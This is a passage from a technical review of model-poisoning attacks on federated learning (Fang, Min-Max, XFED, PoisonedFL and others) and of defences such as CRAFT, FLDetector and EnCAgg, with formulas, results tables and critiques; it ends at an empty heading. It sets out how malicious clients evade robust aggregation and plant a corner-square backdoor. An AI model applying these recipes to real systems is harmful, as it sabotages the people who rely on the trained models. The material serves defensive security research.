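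Baruch and colleagues expect enough honest values to lie beyond the malicious one "with high probability". For 26 honest clients and normally distributed values, the probability is only 28%, because their formula wrongly counts the malicious clients among those whose values might lie farther out. This makes little difference to the damage, because even if fewer than two honest values are higher, the median still falls at or near the top of the honest range.

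The attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest clients' updates without seeing them, using the updates their own clients would have sent if they were honest. This works when all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which Baruch and colleagues assume.

To see how large a shift has to be, they first shifted every client's parameters. On CIFAR-10, a shift of half a standard deviation per round reduced accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%. On MNIST, accuracy fell less, from 96.1% to 89.0%. They then ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients and $z = 1$. Accuracy fell to about 43% with plain averaging, 33% with the trimmed mean, 29% with Bulyan and 20% with Krum.

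Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. If a fifth of the clients are off by one standard deviation, the average is off by only 0.2 standard deviations. Krum may select a malicious update, which carries the whole shift. The trimmed mean discards some of the honest values that would have diluted the shift.

The tested shifts were larger than the formula permits. For ten malicious clients out of 51, it gives a $z$ of about 0.5, half the value used on CIFAR-10. The formula underestimates the shift an attacker can use because it requires the malicious value to be the median, whereas an attacker only needs the server to keep it.

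The same range can also hide a backdoor. With 24% malicious clients and a limit of 0.2 standard deviations, Baruch and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models to misclassify images with a bright square in one corner. The backdoor worked on 81% of such images under the trimmed mean and 95% under Krum, but on only 7% under plain averaging. Accuracy on normal images was 55.6%, 52.5% and 59.1%, respectively.

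### Pointing the aggregate the wrong way

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, attack the direction of the aggregate. A guarantee that the aggregate is close to the honest average isn't enough for training to succeed, because close to convergence the honest average is itself small. A small error can then reverse it. For the loss to fall, the aggregate $\hat x$ and the true gradient $g$ must satisfy

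$$\langle g, \hat x \rangle \ge 0$$

Inner-product manipulation tries to make this negative. Every malicious client sends $-\varepsilon\bar x$, and the best size depends on the defence.

Attackers can use large values against the median. In an example from Xie and colleagues, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1. Two malicious clients send −4 and −2, and the median becomes −0.1. Attackers need small values that are close together to fool Krum. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious ones all send −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because its nearest neighbours include two copies of itself and the honest values 0 and 0.02.

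The median can provably point the wrong way when honest clients outnumber malicious ones by just one and the gradient is small compared with the noise. With 12 malicious clients out of 25, this result requires the average gradient in every coordinate to be below 0.29 standard deviations. A model that trains well eventually meets this condition.

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the theorem for Krum applies only if there are more than 52 honest clients. The CIFAR-10 experiments had only 14 honest clients and 11 malicious ones, but small values of $\varepsilon$ defeated Krum anyway. Krum withstood the attack at $\varepsilon = 10$, which explains why Blanchard and colleagues, who had tested only very long reversed updates, had found it safe against them. With 12 malicious clients, the median failed for every positive $\varepsilon$ tested.

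Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all honest gradients. In their experiments, 44% or 48% of clients are malicious, which is close to the most that these rules can tolerate. The experiments therefore show that the attack is possible, but not how many malicious clients it needs.

### Fitting the attack to the defence

Fang and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem. Let $s_j$ be +1 if parameter $j$ would increase in this round without an attack, and −1 if it would decrease. With $w$ the new shared model without an attack and $w'$ the model with one, the attacker maximises

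$$s^\top (w - w')$$

which pushes every parameter against its natural direction.

They show that the best attack on the trimmed mean is to send values just beyond the honest range on the harmful side. If 20 of 100 clients do this and honest values are normally distributed, the server trims the 20 malicious values from one side and the 20 honest values farthest from them on the other. The average of the remaining values is off by 0.42 standard deviations. The same attack shifts the median by about 0.3 standard deviations.

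To attack Krum, all malicious clients send nearly the same model, $w_t - \lambda s$, and the attacker looks for the largest $\lambda$ at which Krum still selects it. With 20 of 100 clients malicious, a model's Krum score depends on its distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. For a malicious model, 19 of these can be near-copies that add almost nothing to the score, so it needs to be close to only 59 of the 80 honest models.

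An attacker with only partial knowledge estimates the directions and the honest range from the clients it controls. Both this version and the full-knowledge version assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule, although attacks designed for one rule also worked to varying degrees against others. The table shows error rates for neural networks when 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the data is moderately uneven. CH-MNIST contains eight classes of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer.

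| Dataset and rule | No attack | Random noise | Swapped labels | Fang, partial knowledge | Fang, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 11% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| MNIST, median | 6% | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |
| CH-MNIST, Krum | 29% | 30% | 43% | 73% | 81% |
| CH-MNIST, trimmed mean | 17% | 25% | 37% | 69% | 69% |
| CH-MNIST, median | 17% | 20% | 17% | 57% | 63% |

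Attackers with partial knowledge usually did almost as much damage as those with full knowledge, so keeping honest updates secret offers little protection. Under the same attack, the trimmed mean and median did much better on MNIST than on the tissue images.

Fang and colleagues also had the server test updates on a validation set and reject those that raised the loss. This stopped the attack designed for the trimmed mean in some cases but was not effective against the one designed for Krum.

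### Staying as close as an honest client

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks, from 2021, don't depend on a particular aggregation rule. They choose a harmful direction $a$ and make the shift $z$ as large as possible while the malicious update stays about as close to the honest updates as those are to one another. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, give the two conditions as

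$$\text{Min-Max:}\quad \max_j \lVert x_{\text{mal}} - x_j \rVert \le \max_{j,k} \lVert x_j - x_k \rVert$$

$$\text{Min-Sum:}\quad \sum_j \lVert x_{\text{mal}} - x_j \rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

where $x_j$ are the honest updates. If the attacker starts from their exact average, the Min-Sum condition reduces to a simple rule: the malicious update may be as far from the average as the farthest honest update is. Attackers who can't see the honest updates use what their own clients would have sent.

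These limits allow large deviations from the honest average when a model has many parameters. Suppose a model has a million parameters, the honest average update has length 100, and honest updates vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter. Every honest update is then about 1,000 away from the average, in its own random direction. Attackers can also go 1,000 away, but all in the direction opposite to the average, which puts their updates at −900 along the average's direction. If 20% of clients do this, the overall average is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 900 = −100, the exact reverse of the honest average. The malicious updates have length 900 and the honest ones about 1,005, so clipping at the honest length would not affect the malicious updates.

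Shome and Eiers tested these attacks on CIFAR-10 with nine of 25 clients malicious and similar data on every client. They used $z = 1$ for "A little is enough" and $\varepsilon = 10$ for inner-product manipulation. The table shows the final accuracy. DnC, also by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, identifies suspicious directions in the updates and removes the clients whose updates stand out most along them.

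| Rule | "A little is enough" | Inner-product manipulation | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 52.3% | 10.0% | 19.4% | 23.5% |
| Median | 34.8% | 14.0% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 40.5% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 23.7% | 48.0% | 17.7% | 10.0% |
| Bulyan | 23.7% | 43.8% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| DnC | 57.3% | 51.3% | 58.8% | 59.9% |

The first two columns agree with the older papers. Averaging does better than the classical robust rules against "A little is enough", and Krum withstands a large reversed update that defeats the median. Min-Max and Min-Sum defeated all the classical rules. DnC held up well, but it requires the number of malicious clients, or a good upper bound on it, as input.

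The ranking changes with the dataset, so the advantage of averaging in the original CIFAR-10 experiment is not a general rule. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, averaging kept 82% accuracy under both Min-Max and Min-Sum, while Krum and Bulyan fell to 10%. Under "A little is enough", however, averaging reached only 55%, compared with 89% for Krum.

### Attackers that don't communicate

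In all these attacks, the malicious clients pool their information or send the same update. Mouri and colleagues consider this impractical for thousands of infected devices, because the communication could expose them. In their attack, XFED, each malicious client uses only its own data and the shared models it has received. It trains honestly to obtain $\phi$ and then sends

$$\phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert}$$

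The paper calls $\phi$ an update, but its equations define it as the client's whole local model. Under that definition, the attack shrinks every parameter by the same percentage. If $\mu$ is a tenth of the model's norm, each malicious client sends its model with every parameter 10% smaller. All clients start the round from the same shared model, so their local models are similar, and the attackers shift their models in nearly the same direction without communicating.

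The shift must stay within the normal variation between clients, which an isolated attacker can't observe. XFED estimates this variation from recent changes in the shared model. For each parameter, it takes the median of the last few changes and adds four times their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that ignores outliers. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$.

Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on six datasets, usually with 20% malicious clients. The table gives the accuracy lost on MNIST, in percentage points, with 100 clients that held similar data. Accuracy without an attack was between 93% and 95%. SignGuard groups updates by the signs of their values, FLAME removes updates unusually far from the shared model, and FLTrust compares updates with one the server computes from its own trusted data.

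| Defence | XFED | Min-Max | "A little is enough" | Fang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 17.7 | 5.0 | 85.2 |
| Median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 8.0 | 14.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 6.9 | 21.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | 5.3 | not tested |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | 11.3 | not tested |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 | not tested |

XFED severely damaged the performance of SignGuard and FLAME but lowered that of the older rules by only 12 to 15 points. Mouri and colleagues explain that filters like SignGuard and FLAME accept any update that doesn't look like an outlier, while the median and trimmed mean still limit each parameter. In their table, the Fang attack did more damage than XFED to the median and trimmed mean, which contradicts their claim that XFED beats every other attack in all combinations.

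Multi-Krum lost 12 points to the Fang attack, while Krum lost 66 in Fang and colleagues' earlier experiments with the same share of attackers. Averaging several selected updates probably explains much of the difference, although the data in the Multi-Krum test were also less uneven.

When Mouri and colleagues raised the multiplier from four to 100, the damage to plain averaging fell from 81 points to 10. This drop is hard to explain. Robust defences should reject such large updates, but plain averaging rejects none, so the damage should have grown.

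They also simulated 10,000 clients training on shopping records, with 1% selected in each of 500 rounds. XFED reduced accuracy under SignGuard by 22 points with 5% malicious clients and by about 73 points with 20%. Each client in this simulation takes part only about five times, so it would rarely receive two successive shared models, and a real attacker would need some other way to obtain them. The attack removes the need for communication, but at 20% it still requires 2,000 compromised clients.

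FLTrust kept the drop in accuracy from XFED below nine points in all the main tests. Its trusted dataset had only 100 examples, but they had to be representative. On the shopping records, when one class made up 90% of the trusted examples instead of 10%, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% to 60.2%, and the drop from XFED roughly doubled.

### Detecting attacks through compression

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which loses some detail. Shome and Eiers use this loss of detail to detect malicious updates. An update that looks normal by its length or its distance from other updates may still respond differently to compression.

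The CRAFT defence first decompresses the updates and rescales each parameter by its median and spread across clients. The server then compresses and decompresses the rescaled updates itself, so that malicious clients can't supply false measurements. It records five numbers for each client, called the compression footprint: the relative error, the average squared error, the change in direction, the change in the share of values near zero, and the compression ratio.

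The statistic that best separated honest from malicious clients depended on the attack. The share of values near zero accounted for 68% of the separation under "A little is enough", but only 7% under inner-product manipulation, where the squared error mattered most. The 68% figure makes sense because adding one standard deviation to every parameter produces an almost constant vector after rescaling, while honest values scatter around zero.

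The server next looks for the smallest region, centred on one client's footprint, that contains more than half of all footprints. If $d$ is a client's distance from the centre divided by the radius of this region, the client's weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (2d)^4}$$

The server uses these weights to compute a coordinate-wise weighted median of the original decompressed updates. A client halfway to the edge has a weight of 0.5, and one at the edge has a weight of 0.06, so honest clients with unusual footprints also have almost no influence.

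With nine of 25 clients malicious, CRAFT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 54.1% and 58.8% under the four attacks in the earlier table. Across three datasets and six attacks, it was the most accurate of seven methods in seven of the 18 combinations and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. DnC was usually slightly better on the shopping records, but CRAFT doesn't need to know the number of attackers. Without an attack, CRAFT closely matched plain averaging.

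CRAFT depends on honest clients having similar data, so that their footprints form a compact majority. Shome and Eiers gave clients increasingly uneven data and found that the separation under Min-Max fell from 7.0 to 4.0. The attackers' combined weight rose from 0.28% to 1.21%, which is still small. These figures don't show how well the model works for honest clients whose footprints lie outside the majority.

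They also tested an attacker that knows about the defence and adjusts the size of a reversed update to do the most damage after weighting. This made little difference on CIFAR-10 and the shopping records but reduced accuracy further on Fashion-MNIST. The test is weak because the attacker could change only the size of its update, not its shape. An attacker that optimised its update to have an honest footprint might do much better. The extra compression raises the server's processing time on CIFAR-10 from 0.40 to 1.35 seconds per round for 25 clients.

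## Simulated attacks and defences that work across rounds

Most of the attacks in the previous section compute each round's malicious update independently of the previous round. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that these updates can partly cancel out, because they push a parameter up in one round and down in the next. An attacker who always pushes in the same direction does far more damage. Defences can also use information from several rounds, but they then have to allow for honest clients whose updates change over time.

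### How attacks cancel themselves out

Xie and colleagues measured a flipping rate, the share of parameters for which the malicious update changes sign from one round to the next. They trained on MNIST with the trimmed mean and one fake client for every five genuine ones, so δ was about 17%. They compared the Fang attack, which had access to every honest update, with MPAF, a 2022 attack that needs no information about honest clients. MPAF picks a random model at the start and in each round sends the difference between that model and the shared one, scaled up by a very large factor.

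MPAF's flipping rate stayed above 35%. The Fang attack's rate was around 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds but above 40% in the last 1,500 or so. Signs chosen at random would flip 50% of the time. The Fang attack pushes against the honest clients' direction, which probably depends mostly on noise late in training. MPAF reverses its push whenever a parameter passes its target.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose every push has size 1 and the sign flips with probability $f$ in each round, independently of earlier flips. After $T$ rounds, the typical distance a parameter has moved is

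$$\sqrt{T\,\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

For 1,000 rounds, this is 39 when $f = 0.4$ and 95 when $f = 0.1$. If the sign never flips, the parameter moves 1,000. The measured errors fit this pattern. The model's error was high while the Fang attack was fairly consistent, then fell once the signs began to flip. It ended at 5.7% under the Fang attack and 11.3% under MPAF, compared with 2.1% without an attack.

Cancellation doesn't explain every weak result. In the same paper, "A little is enough" raised the trimmed mean's error on CIFAR-10 only from 34.7% to 35.2%. Yet Özfatura and colleagues had found that this attack's offsets point in nearly the same direction from round to round, so they should not cancel.

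### PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues built the PoisonedFL attack on this finding. The attacker randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down and keeps those choices throughout training. A network stops working if its parameters move far enough in almost any random direction, so the attacker doesn't need to know which direction is worst. All fake clients in a round send the same update.

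The attacker adjusts the size of its update according to whether earlier updates worked. It uses the last change in the shared model to estimate which parameters honest clients are changing most, then distributes its own update in a similar way and scales it to the size of that change. It also checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. By chance, half the parameters would move in that direction. In a model with a million parameters, 50.12% would be significant at the 1% level if the parameters moved independently, so even a weak effect is easy to detect. If there is no effect, the server has probably been rejecting the updates, so the attacker makes them smaller.

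This requires only the shared models, which the server sends to every participant. The attacker doesn't need honest clients' updates or data, or to know which defence the server uses. Xie and colleagues consider an attacker who emulates phones on a laptop, and acknowledge that registering fake hospitals or banks would be harder.

The main tests of PoisonedFL had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and selected 10% of clients per round. The table shows the error rate without an attack and then under PoisonedFL. Guessing gives an error rate of 99% on the shopping data, which have 100 classes, and 90% on the other three datasets. FLCert trains separate models on ten groups of clients and lets the models vote.

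| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Shopping records | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2.1% → 90.0% | 15.0% → 90.0% | 8.7% → 99.3% | 34.2% → 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% → 75.3% | 15.6% → 78.1% | 11.1% → 73.6% | 34.8% → 90.0% |
| Median | 4.7% → 86.5% | 20.6% → 87.8% | 16.7% → 70.5% | 34.5% → 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% → 88.7% | 15.4% → 85.4% | 8.4% → 53.9% | 34.7% → 90.0% |
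| Norm clipping | 2.3% → 90.3% | 15.6% → 86.3% | 8.3% → 70.7% | 35.0% → 90.0% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% → 88.7% | 16.7% → 88.4% | 21.5% → 67.3% | 34.8% → 88.8% |
| FLAME | 2.9% → 88.6% | 15.9% → 71.9% | 12.3% → 28.1% | 37.5% → 80.1% |
| FLCert | 3.3% → 88.1% | 17.5% → 71.9% | 18.3% → 43.6% | 37.9% → 90.0% |
| FLDetector | 4.7% → 90.0% | 20.6% → 90.0% | 16.7% → 99.4% | 34.5% → 90.0% |

On the fifth dataset, FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, the error rate rose from 25.6% to 75.2% under the trimmed mean and ended above 91% under the other seven defences. Earlier attacks did much less damage, even though Xie and colleagues gave five of them access to every honest update. On MNIST, none of the earlier attacks raised the error above 13% under any defence except norm clipping and FLDetector. PoisonedFL was clearly weaker than an earlier attack in only two of the 40 combinations of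 dataset and defence. The larger gap was on the shopping records with the trimmed mean, where the Fang attack raised the error to 70.0%.

How far the model's parameters moved explains much of the difference. On the shopping records, the total change in the parameters under Multi-Krum had length 254 with PoisonedFL and at most 25 with any other attack. FLAME limited the change under PoisonedFL to 66, which fits its low error in the table. The filters removed many malicious updates, but Multi-Krum let through 32% and FLAME 44%. Limiting the damage in each round doesn't help much if the remaining damage is always in the same direction, because it adds up over the rounds.

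The size of the malicious updates matters less against some defences than others. When Xie and colleagues used an enormous fixed size instead of an adaptive one, the attack worked about as well against the median, trimmed mean and norm clipping, which limit how far an extreme update can pull the result but still let it have some effect. Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which reject whole updates, stopped the enormous ones.

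On CIFAR-10, adding 60 fake clients to the 1,200 genuine ones was enough to defeat every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. On Fashion-MNIST, it made almost no difference whether the server selected 1% of clients per round or all of them. The attack works in every round, so it doesn't depend on the occasional round in which a small sample gives attackers a majority.

### Looking for the fixed direction

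An attack that pushes in a fixed direction should be easy to notice, so Xie and colleagues designed a defence that counts how many signs in each client's update flip from one round to the next. It averages the counts over recent rounds, divides clients into two groups and removes the group with fewer flips. PoisonedFL's clients never flip a sign, and the defence found them accurately.

The attackers then reversed a small random share of their signs in each round and made the changes to those parameters tiny. Once they reversed more than about 8%, the defence no longer detected them, and the attack still ruined the model. At 8%, two consecutive updates differ in about 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 15% of their signs. Honest clients' signs presumably flipped at a rate close to that, or the defence could still have separated them from the attackers.

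Another defence looked for clients whose updates were nearly identical within a round, but the attackers evaded it by adding different noise to each update. A further defence rescaled the model's total movement to a fixed length at the end of training. This lowered the error, but it remained high because rescaling doesn't change the direction of that movement.

Comparing only consecutive rounds discards most of the evidence. An attacker who reverses 8% of signs at random still pushes each parameter the chosen way in about 92 of every 100 rounds. A running sum for each client would reveal this pattern, as long as clients participate often enough for the server to build one.

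### What a prediction error measures

FLDetector, from 2022, also follows each client, but it looks for the opposite sign of an attack. It assumes that honest updates are predictable because they all come from the same local data, while a malicious client's updates are not. With a curvature estimate $H_t$, the prediction described earlier for client $i$ is

$$\hat g_{i,t} = g_{i,t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

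Suppose $H_t$ is accurate. Let $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ be the client's sampling noise, $d_{i,t}$ the change in its gradient caused by new data, and $a_{i,t}$ any malicious offset. The prediction error is then

$$g_{i,t} - \hat g_{i,t} = (\varepsilon_{i,t} - \varepsilon_{i,t-1}) + d_{i,t} + (a_{i,t} - a_{i,t-1})$$

A constant offset cancels, while a shift in honest data appears in full. The next table applies this to one parameter, where honest noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the offset or data shift is 5. Attackers send exactly 5 when they attack. The score is the average absolute error over ten rounds.

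| Client | Score |
|---|---|
| Honest, same data throughout | 1.1 |
| Honest, data shift once | 1.5 |
| Malicious in every round | 0 |
| Malicious in every second round | 5.0 |
| Honest for five rounds, then malicious for five | 1.1 |

The test easily catches an attacker who switches all the time. One who attacks in longer blocks looks like an ordinary honest client and scores lower than the clinic with the new scanner. An attacker who never stops attacking scores lowest. If the server finds two groups and removes the one with higher scores, it removes the honest clients.

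Something like this seems to have happened when Xie and colleagues ran FLDetector for 300 rounds with all clients, removed those it flagged, and trained a new model with the median. Under the Fang attack and MPAF on MNIST, the final error was 4.7%, the same as for the median without an attack, so FLDetector had apparently found the fake clients. But under Min-Max the error was 95.2%, compared with only 8.5% for the median alone with all the fake clients present. Under PoisonedFL on the shopping records, the error was 99.4% with FLDetector and 70.5% with the median alone. Even missing every fake client wouldn't explain these gaps. The most likely explanation is that FLDetector flagged so many honest clients that the fake ones dominated the rest.

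Other studies found detection errors even without drift. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often couldn't identify malicious clients when honest clients had different data. Dou and colleagues say that existing detectors are especially likely to flag honest clients as malicious when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together.

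Waiting until after an attack to look for malicious clients can reduce false alarms. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* proposes FLForensics, which starts the search once the model has misclassified an input. On CIFAR-10, it accused no honest clients under any of the attacks tested. A simpler version that used only the misclassified input accused more than 10% of honest clients. At that rate, a server with 90 honest clients and ten attackers would accuse at least nine honest clients, even if it caught every attacker.

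### Long and short histories

MUD-HoG keeps two records of each client. Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, designed it to separate attackers from "unreliable" clients, meaning honest ones with some poor data, such as blurred photographs. The short history is an average over the last three rounds, and the long history is the sum of everything the client has sent:

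$$s_{i,t} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{r=t-3}^{t-1} g_{i,r}, \qquad \ell_{i,t} = \sum_{r=1}^{t-1} g_{i,r}$$

The server takes the median of all short histories and flags any client whose short history points more than 90 degrees away from it. This catches clients that reverse their gradients. The server then clusters the remaining short histories by density. The smaller group should contain both unreliable clients and clients that add noise, so the server sorts that group's members by distance from the rest and flags those beyond the largest gap.

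Clients that swap labels are harder to detect from a few rounds, so the server divides the long histories into two clusters and flags the smaller one. Finally, it uses the angle of clients' short histories to look for unreliable clients and halves their weight. It confirms a client as an attacker only after two detections in a row.

In tests with 40 clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Gupta and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 12.5% to 47.5%. The MUD-HoG defence lost between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the geometric median lost between 9 and 13. MUD-HoG's lead over the best alternative was at most 1.5 points. With 11 malicious clients, MUD-HoG detected those that reversed gradients or added noise by round 4 and those that swapped labels by round 6.

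The detection figures count the attackers the server caught but not the honest clients it wrongly flagged. Some false alarms seem unavoidable, because dividing long histories into two clusters always produces a smaller one. If no client swaps labels, the smaller cluster contains honest clients or attackers that earlier steps missed. Every test included at least three clients that swapped labels, so the tests could not reveal this problem.

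Gupta and colleagues assume that malicious clients attack in every round. They expect the long history to expose targeted attackers who sometimes behave honestly, but they leave clients that change roles to future work. A plain sum adapts slowly to change. If a hospital's data change after 100 rounds, the old data still account for half of its history at round 200. A client that turns malicious at round 100 benefits from the same delay.

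PoisonedFL should be more visible in MUD-HoG's long history than in FLDetector's scores, because each fake client's updates add up to a large sum and these sums all point in the same direction. Xie and colleagues did not test the attack against MUD-HoG. MUD-HoG would also need clients to take part often, and in its own experiments all 40 clients took part in every round.

### Comparing whole rounds

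A server can use history without following individual clients. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combines a check within each round with a check between rounds. Within a round, the server divides the updates into two clusters by the angles between them. If even the most similar pair of updates from different clusters has a cosine similarity below 0.02, the server removes the smaller cluster. Otherwise it keeps all the updates. It then takes the median of the remaining updates.

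For the check between rounds, let $\Delta$ be this median and $v$ a running average of past medians. The server computes

$$v \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\Delta \cdot v}{\lVert \Delta\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

If $\alpha$ is zero or negative, the server leaves the model unchanged in that round. Otherwise it moves the model along $v$ with a learning rate proportional to $\alpha$, so it takes smaller steps when the current round is less consistent with earlier rounds.

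When 34% of clients gave every example the same label and 20 clients took part in every round, the method had an MNIST error of 0.95%, compared with 4.4% for the median and 86.1% for Krum. When the server drew 20 of 100 clients per round, the errors were 1.5%, 11.1% and 42.8%. This sampling gives malicious clients a majority in about one round in 37. The method had the lowest error in 17 of 24 MNIST tests, which varied the kind and number of faulty clients. All the methods did worse when each client had examples of only one or two digits, though this one was the most stable.

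Li and colleagues added the check between rounds to protect against sudden, large changes, but their formula doesn't do this reliably because the server includes the current round's median in the running average before comparing the two. Suppose the old average is 1 and the new median is −0.5. The average becomes 0.25, the signs disagree and the server skips the round. If the new median is −10, the average becomes −4.5, the signs agree and the server applies the change at the full learning rate. The server skips a round only if the new median opposes the old average and is no larger in magnitude. Most of the protection against large attacks must therefore come from the clustering and the median.

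The check handles honest drift well. If new data permanently change the honest median from 1 to −0.5, the server skips one round. In the next round, the running average is −0.125, so the signs agree and training continues. No client gets a bad record in the meantime. A slow, consistent attack also passes, because the running average soon includes the attacker's bias.

The method assumes that the honest median usually keeps its direction, which is less true late in training. In the experiments, the number of malicious participants varied only through sampling. Li and colleagues give clients that turn malicious partway through training as a reason for the method, but none of their attack settings includes such a client.

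### Attackers that switch on and off

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each malicious client decides independently in every round whether to poison its update or send an honest one. Such a client could build up trust in a system that scores clients across rounds. EnCAgg instead evaluates each round separately, using a few clients that the server knows to be honest (at least two, and at most half of all honest clients).

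The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most. It sets a radius from the distances between the known honest clients, then groups updates that are densely packed at that radius. It keeps the group containing the known clients, or the nearest group if they are isolated, and removes any member too far from every known honest client. It discards the other groups but temporarily keeps isolated updates, which might come from honest clients with unusual data.

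A small neural network then generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group. The server clusters again with these points included, so an isolated honest update may be close enough to join. The server then averages only the real updates that remain. Because the radius comes from the current round, it adapts as updates shrink during training.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. The percentages are upper limits on the share of malicious updates in a round, since attackers sometimes behave honestly. FLGuardian clusters updates separately for each network layer.

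| Rule | No attack | "A little is enough", 10% | Min-Max, 10% | "A little is enough", 60% | Min-Max, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 37.1% | 43.3% | 16.8% | 15.6% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 71.4% | 17.2% | 17.1% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 32.6% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 53.4% | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| FLGuardian | 81.4% | 80.4% | 80.1% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
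| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 80.4% |

With 10% malicious clients, FLGuardian did almost as well without any known honest clients. With 60%, only EnCAgg still worked. This is reasonable, because a server without trusted information can't tell which of two groups is honest when the malicious one is larger. On a news-recommendation task with up to 80% malicious clients, EnCAgg's ranking score (AUC, where guessing gives 50%) was 62.3%, compared with 65.2% without an attack.

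The server could also ignore every client except those it knows to be honest, as EnCAgg does when its clustering fails. Zhang and colleagues compared EnCAgg with seven other methods but not with this one, so it's unclear how much of the result at 60% comes from the clustering. The seven also didn't include FLDetector or MUD-HoG, which are methods of the kind that intermittent attackers might fool. Against a memoryless rule like the median, skipping rounds only makes an attacker less active.

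Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who know the defence and every honest gradient. These attackers stay close to honest updates in the two directions that the server examines and deviate in the others. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5% with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%, where the other methods fell to between 70% and 76%. The theoretical guarantee is less reassuring, because its bound on the squared distance between an accepted malicious update and an honest one grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the CIFAR-10 network has about 11 million.

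EnCAgg did little harm to honest clients in these tests. Without an attack, it scored within 0.8 percentage points of plain averaging on both image datasets, though this doesn't directly measure how many honest updates it rejected. Drift could also make rejection more likely when several clients change in the same way. If one clinic buys a new scanner, its update might appear isolated, and the server tries to recover isolated updates. If six clinics buy the same scanner, their updates may form a dense group, and the server discards all six unless the known honest clients belong to that group.

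### Making the model less sensitive

Instead of finding malicious clients, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Stability Defense Against Model Poisoning in Federated Learning*, try to make their updates less harmful. A small change $\epsilon$ in the parameters changes the model's outputs by about $J\epsilon$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivative of each output with respect to each parameter. Honest clients therefore add a penalty to their training loss:

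$$\ell_i(w) + \lambda\,\lVert J(w) \rVert_F^2$$

The squared norm $\lVert J \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of the entries of $J$, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If training halves these entries, the same small malicious shift has about half the effect on the outputs. Computing $J$ exactly would take one backward pass through the network per class, so clients estimate its norm from a random combination of outputs, which usually takes one extra pass. An earlier version that penalised only the derivative for the correct class slowed learning slightly.

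The method needs no trusted data, trusted clients or history, and it works with any aggregation rule. However, most clients must be honest and willing to do the extra work. Guo and colleagues tested it with 50 clients, up to ten of them malicious. The attackers knew the honest updates and the server's aggregation rule. The table shows the accuracy gains on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when all clients had similar data.

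| Server's rule | "A little is enough" | Fang |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.8 | 3.2 |
| Median | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Bulyan | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| FLTrust | 2.1 | 0.4 |

The penalty also improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. With uneven data, the trimmed mean's accuracy under the "A little is enough" attack rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. The penalty did not help when an attack had already stopped the model from learning. In most tests it also improved accuracy without an attack, so part of the gain probably comes from better training in general.

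Guo and colleagues report that the penalty reduced the model's instability by up to 99.93%, but they measure instability by $J$, the quantity that training minimises, so the accuracy figures are better evidence. When the server combined the earlier version of the penalty with another defence, FedREDefense, the model was 93.2% accurate on MNIST under an adaptive attack that also kept $J$ small.

The tests don't include attackers who switch on and off, and the method would respond to them no differently. It would also never flag an honest client whose data have changed. A consistent attack such as PoisonedFL is harder to handle because the approximation $J\epsilon$ holds only for small changes, and PoisonedFL adds up small changes until the model has moved a long way. A less sensitive model would probably take longer to fail, but the penalty does nothing to stop the model from moving.

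### Intermittent attackers and drifting data

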